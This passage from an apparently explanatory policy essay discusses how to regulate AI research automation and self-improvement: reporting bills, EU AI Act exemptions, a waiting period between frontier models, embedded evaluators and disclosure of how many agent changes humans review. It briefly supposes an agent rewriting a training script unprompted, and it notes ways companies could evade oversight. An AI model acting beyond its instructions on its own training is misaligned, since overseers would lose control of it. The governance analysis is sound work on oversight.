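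The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, comes closer to addressing self-improvement. It would require a report on an internal model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Because of the word "unprompted", the requirement might cover an agent that rewrote a training script without being told to, but not one that sped up research tenfold on an engineer's instructions. This is one of the few proposed rules that depend on who started the work. It might be easy to avoid, since nearly every agent works from some instruction, however vague.

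The European Union's AI Act has a gap at the same point. It exempts research and development on a model before the model goes on the market. Its preamble also says that the rules for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company might have trouble arguing that a model isn't essential to a product it helps build. But the company could still try to claim the exemption, and regulators might not know that the model exists.

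Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Banning the result would avoid arguments about who directed the research, but someone would still have to decide which systems were too powerful to control, ideally before a company finished building one.

### A waiting period between models

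Amodei's November essay contains the most specific proposal for limiting self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises it. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

This rule is easier to apply than a threshold for speed or autonomy because no one has to work out how much AI contributed to the company's progress. The evaluator only has to establish which model did what work and when, and could do so from the company's access logs. The rule would apply equally to an agent working alone and to an engineer using the new model as an assistant.

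Staff could keep using the old model during the wait, so how much the wait would slow a company depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. A 90-day wait would then set the company back nine days. If the old model gave no help, the wait would set it back 45. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

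Anthropic has adopted a weaker version, a wait of 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no one outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

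That exemption could be large. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 behave better, it was doing safety research and also helping to build a model more capable than itself. A company acting in good faith could classify a lot of this kind of work as permitted.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to the company's records could check both the dates and the exemptions. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress on capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI followed. In November, Amodei proposed requiring every frontier company to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, under a system modeled on bank supervision.

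Unlike an outsider, an embedded evaluator could follow one change from the first suggestion to the final approval, ask a reviewer to explain it, or submit a faulty change to see whether anyone rejected it. They would also see models months before the public, and could check daily whether a waiting period was being kept instead of reconstructing events later.

The commitments have proved hard to keep. thezvi's review of Amodei's second essay says the companies let evaluators in but don't give them an employee's full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and inconvenient. In *AI #197*, from early December, thezvi writes that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluator.

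METR's investigation of Anthropic was a separate project, but it illustrates the problem of secrecy because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish. An evaluator that can see everything but publish little is still useful to the company. For anyone else to benefit, the evaluator must be able to report to somebody, such as an agency that can keep the evidence confidential and order the company to act.

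Bank supervisors have that power, and Amodei's proposals include it too. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would also set capability thresholds that a company couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei gives no values for them. Without such powers, an embedded evaluator who found that a company had crossed its own threshold could do little more than METR did in November.

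### Reports on automation and computing power

Regular reports would be cheaper than resident evaluators and would cover more companies. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want companies to publish information on the science of AI progress, how well AI performs particular research tasks, how far they have automated their own research, how they manage the risks, and the behaviour they train their models to follow. The proposal builds on the workshop findings of Toner and colleagues.

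They would make only part of this compulsory. Congress would legislate on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and documents describing intended behaviour. Companies would share the rest voluntarily, including their progress towards automation. This cautious division fits their aim of recommending only measures that would impose little burden if the danger never materialised. But it would let companies withhold the most relevant figures, and a company whose automation was advancing fastest would have the most reason to do so.

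Fist and colleagues think the commercial objection is manageable. Most leading companies in China and the United States probably know the general technical facts already, and OpenAI and Google published far more detail about their models in 2020 and 2022 than they do now. Anthropic made the opposite judgement when it redacted METR's report.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a report doesn't have to reveal a company's technical methods. A company could disclose what share of its research computing went to agents, how many of the agents' changes people reviewed and how many they rejected, without describing the changes. An auditor could compare the first figure with the company's computing records. These figures wouldn't prove that people understood what they had approved, but it would be useful to know if the review rate fell from 90% to 50% in a year.

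OpenAI has suggested the perplexity of its base models over time as a technical measure for setting the pace of development. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers it from about 7.4 to 6.7. An evaluator could check it by running each model on a text that was not in any model's training data. Like the loss, perplexity would show how fast one part of development was moving but not who made the improvements.

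### Who would bear the cost

These measures all place a heavier burden on companies that take them seriously. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Voluntary rules therefore put the most careful companies at a disadvantage. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

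In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the proposals because they come from Anthropic, which is currently winning the race it wants to slow down. He also questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A leading company does stand to gain from rules that hold everyone in place, which is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write them. But that isn't an argument against waiting periods or embedded evaluators themselves, and both would restrict the leader first.

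Competition between countries is harder to deal with. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he pairs his domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Fist and colleagues want governments to invest in methods that would let rivals verify an agreement without trusting each other. Existing methods can help confirm how a company trained a model, but an agreement to keep people in charge of the research would also need evidence of who made the decisions.
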